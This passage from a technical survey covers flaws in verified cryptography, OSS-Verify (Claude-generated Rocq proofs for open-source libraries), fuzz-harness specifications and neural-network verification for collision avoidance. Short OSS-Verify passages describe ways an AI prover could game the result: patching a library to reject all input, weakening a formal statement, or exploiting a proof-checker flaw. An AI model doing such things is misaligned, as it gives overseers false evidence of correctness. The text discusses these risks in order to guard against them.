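The standard requires 1,665, so the error was in the specification rather than the program. Any attempt to prove that the two agreed would have failed. Cryspen's documentation still listed the module as verified because the build system accepted the proof without checking it.

Another of the ML-KEM specifications left out a step of the encryption, and again the program was right. The remaining bug was a false lemma stating that numbers between 0 and 4,095 always fit in a single bit. The build skipped slow proofs by default, including this one, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever ran them. This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that every change must pass verification of all the code. On February 19, Symbolic Software (2026) reported a false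 assumption about multiplication in the proofs for digital signatures. Contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything, so proofs that rely on them guarantee nothing.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unproved code and four in specifications and proofs. Nadim Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, and the dispute with Cryspen was bitter, so neither side is neutral. But the arithmetic above is easy to check, and VulnCheck's public vulnerability record, *libcrux before cryptographic implementation bug fixes*, lists several of the errors in unproved code. Kobeissi found the same kinds of gap in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though the two projects differ a lot in how they document their proofs and whether they run them automatically. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) also reports gaps in the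 tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into the language used for the proofs.

None of the three errors in the ML-KEM proofs made libcrux compute a wrong answer. Cryspen was also testing its algorithms against standard examples with known results, and for the modules with unchecked proofs, those tests were the better evidence. If the company had believed its own documentation and dropped the tests, it would have had very little evidence that those modules were correct.

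### How often proved code fails

Verification researchers often say that proved code rarely fails and that errors occur at its boundaries. The published searches for errors mostly support this. None found a program that passed a complete, checked proof and then computed something its specification forbade.

This is partly true by definition. If the proof tool is sound, proved code cannot violate its specification under the stated assumptions, so people attribute any remaining failure to something else, as they did with Verdi's memory crash. But an engineer deciding whether to drop a test needs to know whether the test would have caught the failure, however people classify it. A test with a large enough backlog would have exposed Verdi's crash, and tests did expose CompCert's six front-end bugs.

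The searches for errors also differ in strength. Csmith's designers tuned its test programs to break the proved code, and ran that code on a vast number of them. The search of the distributed systems relied more on careful reading, which is better at finding a wrong assumption than a rare miscalculation. Symbolic Software looked for gaps between Cryspen's claims and Cryspen's proofs, so its findings cannot show how common such gaps are elsewhere.

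The boundaries often fail, but which boundary fails depends on what people checked. Intel's checkers had exposed many false environment constraints before manufacture, and most of the bugs that escaped came from specifications. Verdi and Chapar apparently had no such checks, and wrong assumptions about the network, the disk and the operating system caused most of the bugs in the distributed systems. Fonseca's team then built a set of tests for the specifications, tools and surroundings of the proved code, but not for the code itself. These tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

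## Proofs written by Claude for 123 open-source libraries

Many of the errors in proved systems were in material that people had written around the proofs, such as specifications and connecting code. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced OSS-Verify, a project in which nobody writes a specification by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Nickolai Zeldovich, who co-wrote the proof about the xv6 kernel, was one of the project's researchers.

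### From fuzz test to theorem

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many random inputs and watching for crashes. A library can't run by itself, so its developers write a fuzz harness, a small program that passes random bytes to some of the library's functions. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such harnesses continuously for open-source projects, so these libraries already had them.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how OSS-Verify turns a harness into a theorem. A compiler combines the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V, an openly specified processor design. It also inserts checks that crash the program if it touches memory it shouldn't or does something that the C language leaves undefined. Otherwise, such errors might silently corrupt data. A tool then combines the machine code with mathematical descriptions of the processor and of a Linux process,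 and generates this claim:

*for every input smaller than 64 MB, every modeled response of the operating system and every modeled memory layout, the program finishes normally*

The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Fuzzers mostly try short inputs because those run faster, but some of the bugs OSS-Verify found appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

The theorem sometimes covers more than crashes. Many harnesses compress the input, decompress it and deliberately crash if the result differs from the original. A proof that such a harness never crashes also proves that the compression is lossless for every input below the limit.

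Claude writes the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant. Rocq's kernel, the small part that checks proofs, accepts or rejects it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude tries to prove it.

The team applied this method to 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. A typical program in the report has 18,000 machine instructions and a 600,000-line proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. The proofs total about 180 million lines. No human team could have written that much, since the far smaller seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years to verify. Lim and colleagues list the cost of the model's generated text among the things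 still to reduce.

### Checking the proof without trusting the prover

Language models often produce convincing nonsense. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this hardly matters when they write proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying, without knowing who found the factors. Similarly, people can rely on a proof that Rocq has accepted without understanding Claude or reading 180 million lines.

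The proofs in OSS-Verify are therefore about ordinary code. They provide evidence about the libraries, but none about whether Claude will behave well on its next task. Proving something about a language model's own behavior would be a very different problem.

Checking the proof is enough only if the AI can't change the statement being proved. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of AI systems that translate mathematics into formal language. The researchers gave one system a deliberately false step, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The system's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is never true and any conclusion follows from it, including 51. A checker would accept a proof of the translated statement because every step would be valid.

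An ordinary program generated the theorems in OSS-Verify, so Claude could not write its own assumptions into them. This is an advantage over the xv6 project, in which an agent's theorem about power failures assumed that the disk reset itself at every restart.

But Claude could change the library, and the easiest way to stop a library from crashing is to make it refuse all input. OSS-Verify penalized patches to discourage this, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for auditing. Where Claude patched a library, the proof covers only the patched version, and its users still depend on somebody having read the patch.

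The checker is also part of the trusted base, along with the compiler that built it and the computer it runs on. An AI agent that makes thousands of attempts, and is rewarded when one succeeds, might well find and use a flaw in the checker that a mathematician would rarely stumble on, and so get a false proof accepted. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind. A separate tool for validating them, called comparator, is becoming standard.

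### The processor that most people don't use

The biggest limitation Anthropic acknowledges is that OSS-Verify's programs ran in a different environment from the usual one. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes the company as saying that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. OSS-Verify's programs were single-threaded, ran on RISC-V and contained a simpler C library called musl. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover problems with threads, dynamic linking or misbehaving hardware.

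Even so, much of the evidence should carry over, since a mistake in the C source usually affects every processor. The exceptions are compiler errors and code written for one type of processor. One of the libraries, simdjson, gets its speed from instructions that differ between processors, so its x86 users may be running code that the RISC-V proof does not cover. The error in Cryspen's hash function was likewise in code that only some processors ran. A maintainer who stopped fuzzing the x86 version because of a RISC-V proof would lose evidence that the proof does not replace.

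Leip works for Zellic, a security company that has begun to extend such proofs to x86 and glibc, where they are much harder than for RISC-V and musl. For example, glibc compares some strings before a program's own code starts. Musl's RISC-V code for comparing two strings has 14 instructions, while the version glibc uses on Zellic's processor has 316, including 45 jumps. About six weeks after starting the project, Zellic published a proof covering a complete run of one small x86 program.

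Zellic had to accept narrow assumptions about the environment to get this result. Its theorem applies to one specific processor model and assumes, among other things, that the operating system never refuses certain requests for memory, whereas OSS-Verify's theorems cover every modeled response of the operating system. Zellic's theorem also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up. The theorem covers a more common kind of machine than OSS-Verify does, but in a smaller range of circumstances.

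### A second read that the proof does not cover

Lim and colleagues, who have spent a decade on fuzzing, have a more basic objection, which would remain even if the proofs covered every processor. They think a fuzz harness makes a poor specification because it usually calls the library in one fixed way, and the proof covers only that way.

They illustrate this with a small library that reads a stream of bytes in chunks. A client opens the stream, reads from it as often as it likes, and closes it. The library keeps two numbers, cap for the length of the stream and pos for how far the client has read. In simplified form, the reading function is

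```
read(len):
    if pos >= cap then return 0
    if len > cap  then len := cap
    copy len bytes, starting at pos, to the client
    pos := pos + len
    return len
```

The third line should stop the client from reading past the end, but it compares len with the length of the whole stream instead of the part that remains. The fuzz harness opens a stream, requests 64 bytes once and closes it. The request starts with pos at 0, so the whole stream remains and the comparison is correct. For example, the request returns 20 bytes from a 20-byte stream and 64 from a 1,000-byte stream. The harness doesn't crash on any input, and a proof of this is valid.

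Now suppose that a client reads 40 bytes at a time from a 64-byte stream, whose bytes have the numbers 0 to 63:

| | pos before | Bytes copied | pos after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First read | 0 | 0 to 39 | 40 |
| Second read | 40 | 40 to 79 | 80 |

In the second read, 40 is less than 64, so the function leaves len unchanged and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the stream. Those bytes could hold anything the program had stored there, such as part of a password. The client used the function correctly, since it is meant for reading in chunks.

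This library is invented, so Lim and colleagues also measured how much of real libraries the fuzz harnesses call. Across 29 libraries with published OSS-Verify proofs, the harnesses called an average of 22.1% of the functions each library offers to clients. For cJSON, which reads and writes the JSON data format, the figure was 6.5%.

These percentages probably understate the proofs' value for security. They count only the functions the harness calls by name, but one call to a parser can run thousands of lines of internal code. Developers also tend to fuzz the functions that handle untrusted data, where an attacker is most likely to get in. But the percentages don't reflect the order of calls, so even a harness that called every function could miss the second read.

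### A harness for every legal client

Lim and colleagues propose a verification harness that can produce every legal sequence of calls and no illegal ones. A harness that called the functions in random order would soon close a stream it had never opened, and the resulting crash would be due to an error in the client.

Their harness for the example treats its input as a list of commands. Each command has one byte that selects open, read or close and another that gives a length. The harness tracks whether a stream is open, skips a read or close if no stream is open, and closes the current stream before opening another. A 70-byte input that opens a 64-byte stream and then reads 40 bytes twice crashes the program. Nobody can therefore prove that the harness never crashes, and attempting the proof exposes the bug.

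AI agents wrote the harnesses for the 29 libraries. One agent worked out the rules from the code and documentation, for instance that a client may not read after closing. Others turned these rules into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and into a program. The researchers then reviewed the results by hand. Average coverage rose to 89.3% of the functions. The researchers left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two cryptographic libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because a harness for either would have been too large to review properly.

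Even the harness in the example does not produce every legal client. It takes the remainder after dividing the requested length by 64, so it never requests exactly 64 bytes, the only length the original fuzz harness uses. It stores each stream's length in a single byte, so no stream can exceed 255 bytes. It also keeps only one stream open at a time, although Lim and colleagues criticize the fuzz harness for ignoring clients that have several. These gaps are easy to close but also easy to miss, even in a program of about 50 lines meant to cover every legal client.

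Verification harnesses are harder to prove because the number of calls has no fixed limit. If there is only one read, a prover can follow the program from start to finish, but for any number of reads it needs an invariant like those in the Intel and Airbus proofs. Here, the invariant is that pos is never greater than cap. If the third line limited len to cap − pos, pos + len could never exceed cap, and the invariant would hold after every read. With the faulty line, pos goes from 40 to 80 while cap is 64, so the proof fails.

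In a real library, the invariant has to describe every data structure that persists between calls, and the prover has to establish it for machine code, which lacks the source's names and types. Lim and colleagues have not proved their harnesses, but published them as challenges for others. A verification harness also works as a fuzz test, and they found new bugs when they used theirs that way. They don't give a number or describe the bugs, but so far the better specification has been more useful for testing than for proof.

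Neither Anthropic nor Theorem appears to have replied publicly. Theorem's earlier *lf-lean* makes the opposite case, in favor of software-generated specifications. It describes a tool that takes any program written in Rocq and generates the theorem that a correct translation into Lean must satisfy. Nobody has to write a new specification for each program, so the method can handle any amount of code. This is convincing for translation, because the original program defines what the new one should do. A library has no such original to define how clients may use it. That information is partly in the documentation and partly in the code, which may be wrong.

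### What is scarce when proofs are cheap

Lim and colleagues conclude that the hard question is now what to prove rather than how. Tolmach and Klaus had reached the same view a few weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Their company sells verification, but the research they cite supports them. When AI models wrote formal descriptions of real distributed systems, nearly all had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the code. In another study, an agent produced formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. The proof system accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. AI judges can't yet be relied on to catch such errors. In a study of program specifications, they missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

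People therefore still have to read the specifications, but proof greatly reduces how much they must read. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the ARM machine code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, but they depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read the specifications and processor description in 260 hours, while reading the proofs would take more than 30 years of full-time work.

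Leip points out that some of this reading needs to be done only once, because proofs about different programs can share the processor description and the proof checker. But each program needs its own statement of what it must do. The scarce resource is the time of people who know what the program is for and can tell whether a formal statement expresses that purpose.

Testing can help make better use of that time. OSS-Verify's researchers also had Claude write an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal account of Python. Python has no official formal definition, so no proof could show that this account was right. According to OpenNET, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and the other 850 or so differed because of edge cases that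 the researchers already knew about.

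## Neural networks that advise aircraft to avoid collisions

Every proof described so far concerns a program or circuit whose parts somebody chose for a reason. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. Training, rather than a person, sets the weights, and they seldom reveal what the network does. Bollig shows two networks with three hidden neurons each. The weights of the first are all 1, −1 or 0, and anyone can work out from them that it outputs the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and what it computes is much less clear.

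The learned system closest to the industrial cases is a set of 45 small neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes near, ACAS Xu tells the drone's remote pilot whether to turn, which way and how sharply. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that the system's designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. The table takes up more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained the 45 networks to approximate it. Together, the networks take up less than 3 MB.

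Each network takes in five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The choice of network depends on the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude, which has nine possible values, and the previous advice, which has five. The network gives a score to each of five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

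A specification was available partly because the inputs are physical quantities, so "the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost straight ahead" can be written as a pair of inequalities. The table also gives a right answer at millions of points. Finally, aviation has a standard definition of the outcome to prevent, a near midair collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

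The networks appear never to have gone into service. Katz and colleagues called them an early prototype. ACAS Xu itself has flown in demonstrations on a NASA aircraft, but the verification studies published since 2017 report no aircraft that relies on the networks. Researchers still use them as a benchmark for comparing verification tools.

### How a neural-network verifier works

The neurons inside these networks apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a network's outputs satisfy a condition for every input in a given set. Suppose a tiny network computes

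y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

for a and b between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.

The simplest method tracks ranges of values through the network, like the abstract interpretation that Dassault used. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of ReLU(b − a), so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak. For y to reach 2, a − b and b − a would both have to equal 1, which is impossible because one is the negative of the other, but the method loses that relationship by tracking only ranges.

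Splitting on the sign of a − b solves the problem:

```
if a >= b:   ReLU(b - a) = 0,   so y = a - b <= 1
if a <= b:   ReLU(a - b) = 0,   so y = b - a <= 1
```

Once a verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is a linear function and easy to analyze. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2^300 combinations of signs, or about 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, so probably no method is fast on every network. Practical verifiers are designed to check both signs separately for as few ReLUs as possible.

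One way to avoid splitting is to replace each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The a and b cancel, so the proof needs no split. Proofs for larger networks usually do, because the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up. In a method called branch and bound, the verifier splits one ReLU, draws tighter lines in each half and repeats the process where necessary. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the best tools in both 2025 and 2026 combined branch and bound with straight-line bounds and ran on graphics processors.

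### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Reluplex was the first tool to prove properties of networks this large. It extends the simplex method, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, and searches for an input that violates the property. It treats a ReLU's input and output as separate unknowns, temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function, and then tries to correct them. Only after five corrections to a ReLU does it split the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others.

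They tested ten properties, some on one network and some on many:

| | Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 |
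| 4 | Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and coming from the left: "strong right" | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear" | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer | |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | False | 11 |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved | 28 |
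| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear" | Proved | 5.5 |

Altogether, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing, and ran out of time on five problems.

The 35 counterexamples to the second property revealed an error in the specification rather than in the networks. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn after the intruder is far away, which Katz and colleagues judged acceptable. The counterexample to the eighth property revealed a real defect, because the network's advice for that input differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

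These problems are now easy for verification tools. The 2026 competition included 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports a series of problems that seem to come from the first property. The fastest tool solved each in about two seconds or less, and slower tools took up to 40 seconds. Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per network on that property, though newer hardware accounts for some of the difference.

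### Can the verifiers be trusted?

Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been far too slow. It measured the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error was too large. Katz and colleagues say these checks raise confidence but don't guarantee soundness.

Later tools have had ordinary bugs as well. The competition's organizers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give only 10 for a right one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. Some test problems have answers known in advance, and others contain counterexamples deliberately made hard to find. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or as missing a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer and solved 3,164 problems. A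 tool called nnenum gave 58, and an early version of a new tool gave 955. The count covers many kinds of network besides ACAS Xu, and it doesn't separate false proofs, which are dangerous, from missing counterexamples, which are mostly a nuisance.

As with OSS-Verify, the remedy is a proof that a small independent program can check. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the verifier Marabou can already produce such proofs, but they are large, and producing them requires turning off some of Marabou's speed improvements. They propose proving the property for a smaller network, then proving that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original. They had not yet tested the idea. The competition's organizers hope to require checkable proofs eventually, but don't yet. Until then,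 running two unrelated verifiers on the same problem is a reasonable precaution, and for networks this small it takes little extra computation.

### Why correct advice can still lead to a collision

All ten of the Reluplex properties concern the network's output at a single moment. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties sanity checks. They found a case where the advice was sensible at every moment but still led to a near collision.

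Suppose the intruder is just above the aircraft, and the network advises the pilot to descend. The pilot reacts three seconds late and is still following an older instruction to climb, so the aircraft rises past the intruder. The network then advises a climb because the intruder is below, but by now the pilot has begun to descend. The two aircraft can stay at nearly the same altitude until they meet, although no single piece of advice was wrong.

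Safety is therefore a closed-loop property. It depends on what happens over time as the network's advice moves the aircraft and so changes the network's next inputs. Proving safety requires a model of the aircraft, the pilot and the intruding aircraft as well as the network.

### Following every possible encounter

Because ACAS Xu was not publicly available, Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified systems inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family. VerticalCAS advises climbing or descending, and HorizontalCAS advises turning. Both use small networks trained on tables. The VerticalCAS networks give the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time, which left open whether the differences in the other 5.1% mattered.

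One method, reachability analysis, divides all possible situations into small cells. A verifier determines which advice the network could give within each cell. A program then calculates where the aircraft could be one second later.

Suppose that in one cell the intruder is flying level, 200 to 210 feet above the aircraft, and the aircraft is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. If the network advises a descent, the basic model has the pilot accelerate downward at 12.2 feet per second squared. One second later, the intruder is between 204.1 and 216.1 feet above, and the aircraft is descending at 10.2 to 12.2 feet per second. The program marks every cell that overlaps this new region as reachable. If the network might also give other advice somewhere in the cell, the program does the same for that advice.

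The process starts from every situation in which the system could begin to give advice and repeats second by second. The new regions are always slightly too large, so the program marks every situation that could occur and may also mark some that could not. If the program never marks a cell with a near collision, and the set of marked cells eventually stops changing, the system is safe for all later times.

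For VerticalCAS, this took 653,600 cells, 52.5 million verifier queries and about five and a half hours of processor time. The set of marked cells stopped changing 29 seconds after the aircraft lost horizontal separation, and none of the cells contained a near collision. The aircraft were always at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation.

Julian and Kochenderfer then modeled a less predictable pilot. If the acceleration could differ from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, the guaranteed separation fell to 101 feet, one foot more than the limit. At 6 feet per second squared, the proof failed. It also failed for a pilot with a three-second delay, for the reason described above, but succeeded after they added a rule that prevents the system from reversing its advice more than once.

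HorizontalCAS was harder to verify, requiring 74 million cells, 14.8 billion questions and 227 hours of processor time. The original proof holds only if the pilot turns at exactly the expected rate and the intruder flies perfectly straight. After Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to give warnings more often, they could allow each aircraft's turn rate to vary by 0.2 degrees per second. When they allowed the measured position to be wrong by up to 5%, the verifier took about a hundred times as long and the proof failed. It also failed when the intruder was as fast as the drone, since such an intruder can chase the drone in the model.

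A failed proof doesn't show that the system is dangerous, because the cells may have been too coarse or the collision may depend on something very unlikely. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that reachability analysis classifies a system as unsafe even if the only way a collision could happen is through a pattern of accelerations that aircraft would hardly ever follow.

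### Reusing a proof about safe maneuvers

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from an existing proof about a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are allowed in each situation. The proof shows that any controller that always obeys the rule is safe forever. It uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. The remaining step is to show that the network obeys the rule. This concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, so the method doesn't have to follow the aircraft through time.

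They explain the idea with one car following another. With round numbers, suppose the car is 25 meters behind, is closing the gap at 10 meters per second, can brake at 5 meters per second squared and makes one decision per second. The envelope allows any acceleration that still leaves enough room to brake afterwards. Stopping from a closing speed of v takes v²/10 meters.

| Acceleration | Gap after one second | Room needed to brake | Allowed |
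|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 m | 10 m | yes |
| 1 m/s² | 14.5 m | 12.1 m | yes |
| 2 m/s² | 14 m | 14.4 m | no |

If the network never chooses a forbidden acceleration, the car can still stop after every decision, however long the trip. This property is an invariant, like those in the Intel and Airbus proofs.

The formula for braking distance contains v², and most neural-network verifiers don't accept conditions with squares or products. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a tool that replaces such curves with straight lines, calls nnenum to analyze the network, and then checks every apparent counterexample against the exact formula. In the car example, the tool took about two minutes to prove the car safe for unlimited time in every situation the envelope covers. The best of the conventional closed-loop tools they tried proved safety for a tenth of a second in 0.009% of those situations.

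Teuber and colleagues checked a larger set of VerticalCAS networks, with 270 ReLUs each, against an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. Each network handles a different previous piece of advice. They examined eight of the nine, leaving out the one for "clear of conflict". The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and the tool listed every region of inputs in which they gave unsafe advice, 113,874 in all. In one example, the advice changes from climbing to descending, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

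The number of regions is a poor measure of how often the networks fail, because some regions may be tiny or impossible to reach. Teuber and colleagues consider every situation from which the envelope still guarantees an escape, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer consider only situations that can arise when their networks have been giving advice from the start. This is one reason the two studies can reach different conclusions about similar systems, along with their different networks and assumptions about the pilot.

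The two safe networks do not make a safe system either. Each piece of advice determines which network is used next, so a safe network can be followed by an unsafe one. The analysis also ignores "clear of conflict" as an output, so it doesn't cover cases where a network gives no warning when it should.

Teuber and colleagues also report a case in which testing was misleading. They trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash. If the steps were independent, the 3/n rule would support a claim of at most one crash in 10,000 steps. But the verifier found unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The crashes required particular sequences of gusts that almost never occurred in the simulator, which chose gusts uniformly at random. Neither the test nor the proof shows whether those sequences occur in real weather.

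### Newer work on small controllers

Recent research has moved toward controllers that come with their own safety argument. The cersyve benchmark in the 2026 competition contains nine control tasks, each with two to six inputs. Each task pairs the controller with a second network, called a safety certificate, that defines a set of safe states. The verifier has to prove that every state in this set satisfies the safety limits and that the controller keeps the system within the set. This resembles the envelope method, except that training produces the envelope, so nobody has to derive it by hand.

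Another benchmark asks for a proof that the controller of a small four-rotor drone always brings it back to a steady state. To make the problem suitable for ordinary verifiers, the benchmark replaces the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to imitate them. A proof therefore applies only to this simulated drone. To extend it to a real one, someone must also show how closely the network matches the equations and how closely the equations match the drone.

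Other work addresses weaknesses in the earlier proofs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound to whole feedback systems, and *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) covers controllers that operate without exact position or speed data. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial for control engineers on the competition's winning tool. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) returns to the 45 ACAS Xu networks and calculates upper and lower limits on the probability of violating the second Reluplex property, rather than checking whether any input violates it. These limits are more useful when a few violations are inevitable, but calculating them requires knowing how likely each input is.

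All these methods work best with few inputs. HorizontalCAS needed 74 million cells for three inputs, with both speeds fixed. Dividing each speed into ten ranges would multiply the number of cells by 100. A controller that takes camera images as input has thousands of inputs, so nobody can divide its input space into cells this way.

### What the proofs assume

The specification is the strongest part of the case, because everyone agrees on what a near midair collision is and the closed-loop proofs address it directly. The specification is still incomplete, since a system that warned constantly might never allow a collision and would be useless. The tables balance safety against unnecessary warnings, and no proof covers that balance. Properties of single outputs are less reliable specifications, as the 35 harmless counterexamples show.

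The environment assumptions are the weakest part:

| | Julian and Kochenderfer, vertical | Julian and Kochenderfer, horizontal | Teuber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Flies level | Turns at most 0.2° per second and is slower than the drone | Flies level |
| Pilot | Obeys, with acceleration within 5 ft/s² of the expected value | Obeys, with turn rate within 0.2° per second of the expected value | Obeys with at least a minimum acceleration |
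| Sensors | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Timing | Advice every second, and no delay unless the system has the extra rule about reversals | Advice every second, no delay | At least 6 seconds until horizontal separation is lost |

These assumptions are narrower than those the systems' designers made. When Julian and Kochenderfer calculated the HorizontalCAS table, they assumed that the intruder turns left or right at 1 degree per second half of the time. Almost every encounter in that model would break the proof's assumption within a few seconds. The VerticalCAS table allows for an intruder that climbs or descends, but the proof does not. Teuber and colleagues looked briefly at such intruders and found counterexamples even for the two networks that had been safe.

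No study reports checking these assumptions against recorded flights, although doing so would be straightforward. Checkers like Intel's could run on radar recordings and count how often real intruders turn faster than 0.2 degrees per second or pilots take three seconds to respond. This probably happens very often, and the counts would show which assumptions most need to be relaxed in the next proof.

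The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas an aircraft's computer rounds every result. They depend on the verifier being correct, too. Teuber and colleagues rely on nnenum, which had 58 incorrect or incomplete answers in the 2026 competition. Those answers may not affect the aircraft results, but a certification authority would want to know about them.

### Which tests the proofs could replace

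None of these studies reports that anyone dropped a test because of a proof. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work on collision avoidance simulated 1.5 million encounters. If none had ended in a collision, the 3/n rule would support a claim of at most two collisions per million encounters like those simulated. The proofs can't replace those simulations, because the simulations can include pilots who respond late, intruders that turn and inaccurate sensors, which the proofs mostly exclude. Flight tests and tests on the aircraft's own computer are also still necessary.

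Proofs could replace tests that sample a network's output in a well-defined region. To test the third Reluplex property, an engineer would feed the network thousands of situations with an intruder close ahead and check that it never outputs "clear". A proof covers every such situation, and it needs no assumptions about pilots or intruders because it concerns only the network's output. Airbus did something similar when it replaced unit tests of single functions with proofs. In both cases, proving that one part is correct doesn't guarantee that the whole system is correct.

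Proof would save the most work after retraining. A programmer who fixes one line of code can often argue that the rest of the program works as before. But retraining can change every weight in a network, so engineers would have to repeat all earlier tests of its outputs. With current tools, they could instead recheck the ten Reluplex properties on all 45 networks in an afternoon.

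## Robustness certificates for image classifiers

A few inequalities specified what the ACAS Xu networks should do, but nobody can write inequalities over thousands of pixel values that pick out pictures of dogs. Most proofs about classifiers therefore concern local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every input within a small distance of a given image. Researchers call such a proof a robustness certificate.

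### What one certificate establishes

A classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest one. Let f_i(x) be the score of label i for the image x, and suppose the network picks label c for a particular image x*. The network is locally robust at x* for the distance ε if

f_c(x) ≥ f_i(x) for every label i and every image x whose pixel values all differ from those of x* by at most ε

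CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three color values, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers, each at one of 256 levels. Researchers often set ε to two levels, written as 2/255. Each number can then take five values, so a single certificate covers about 10^2147 images.

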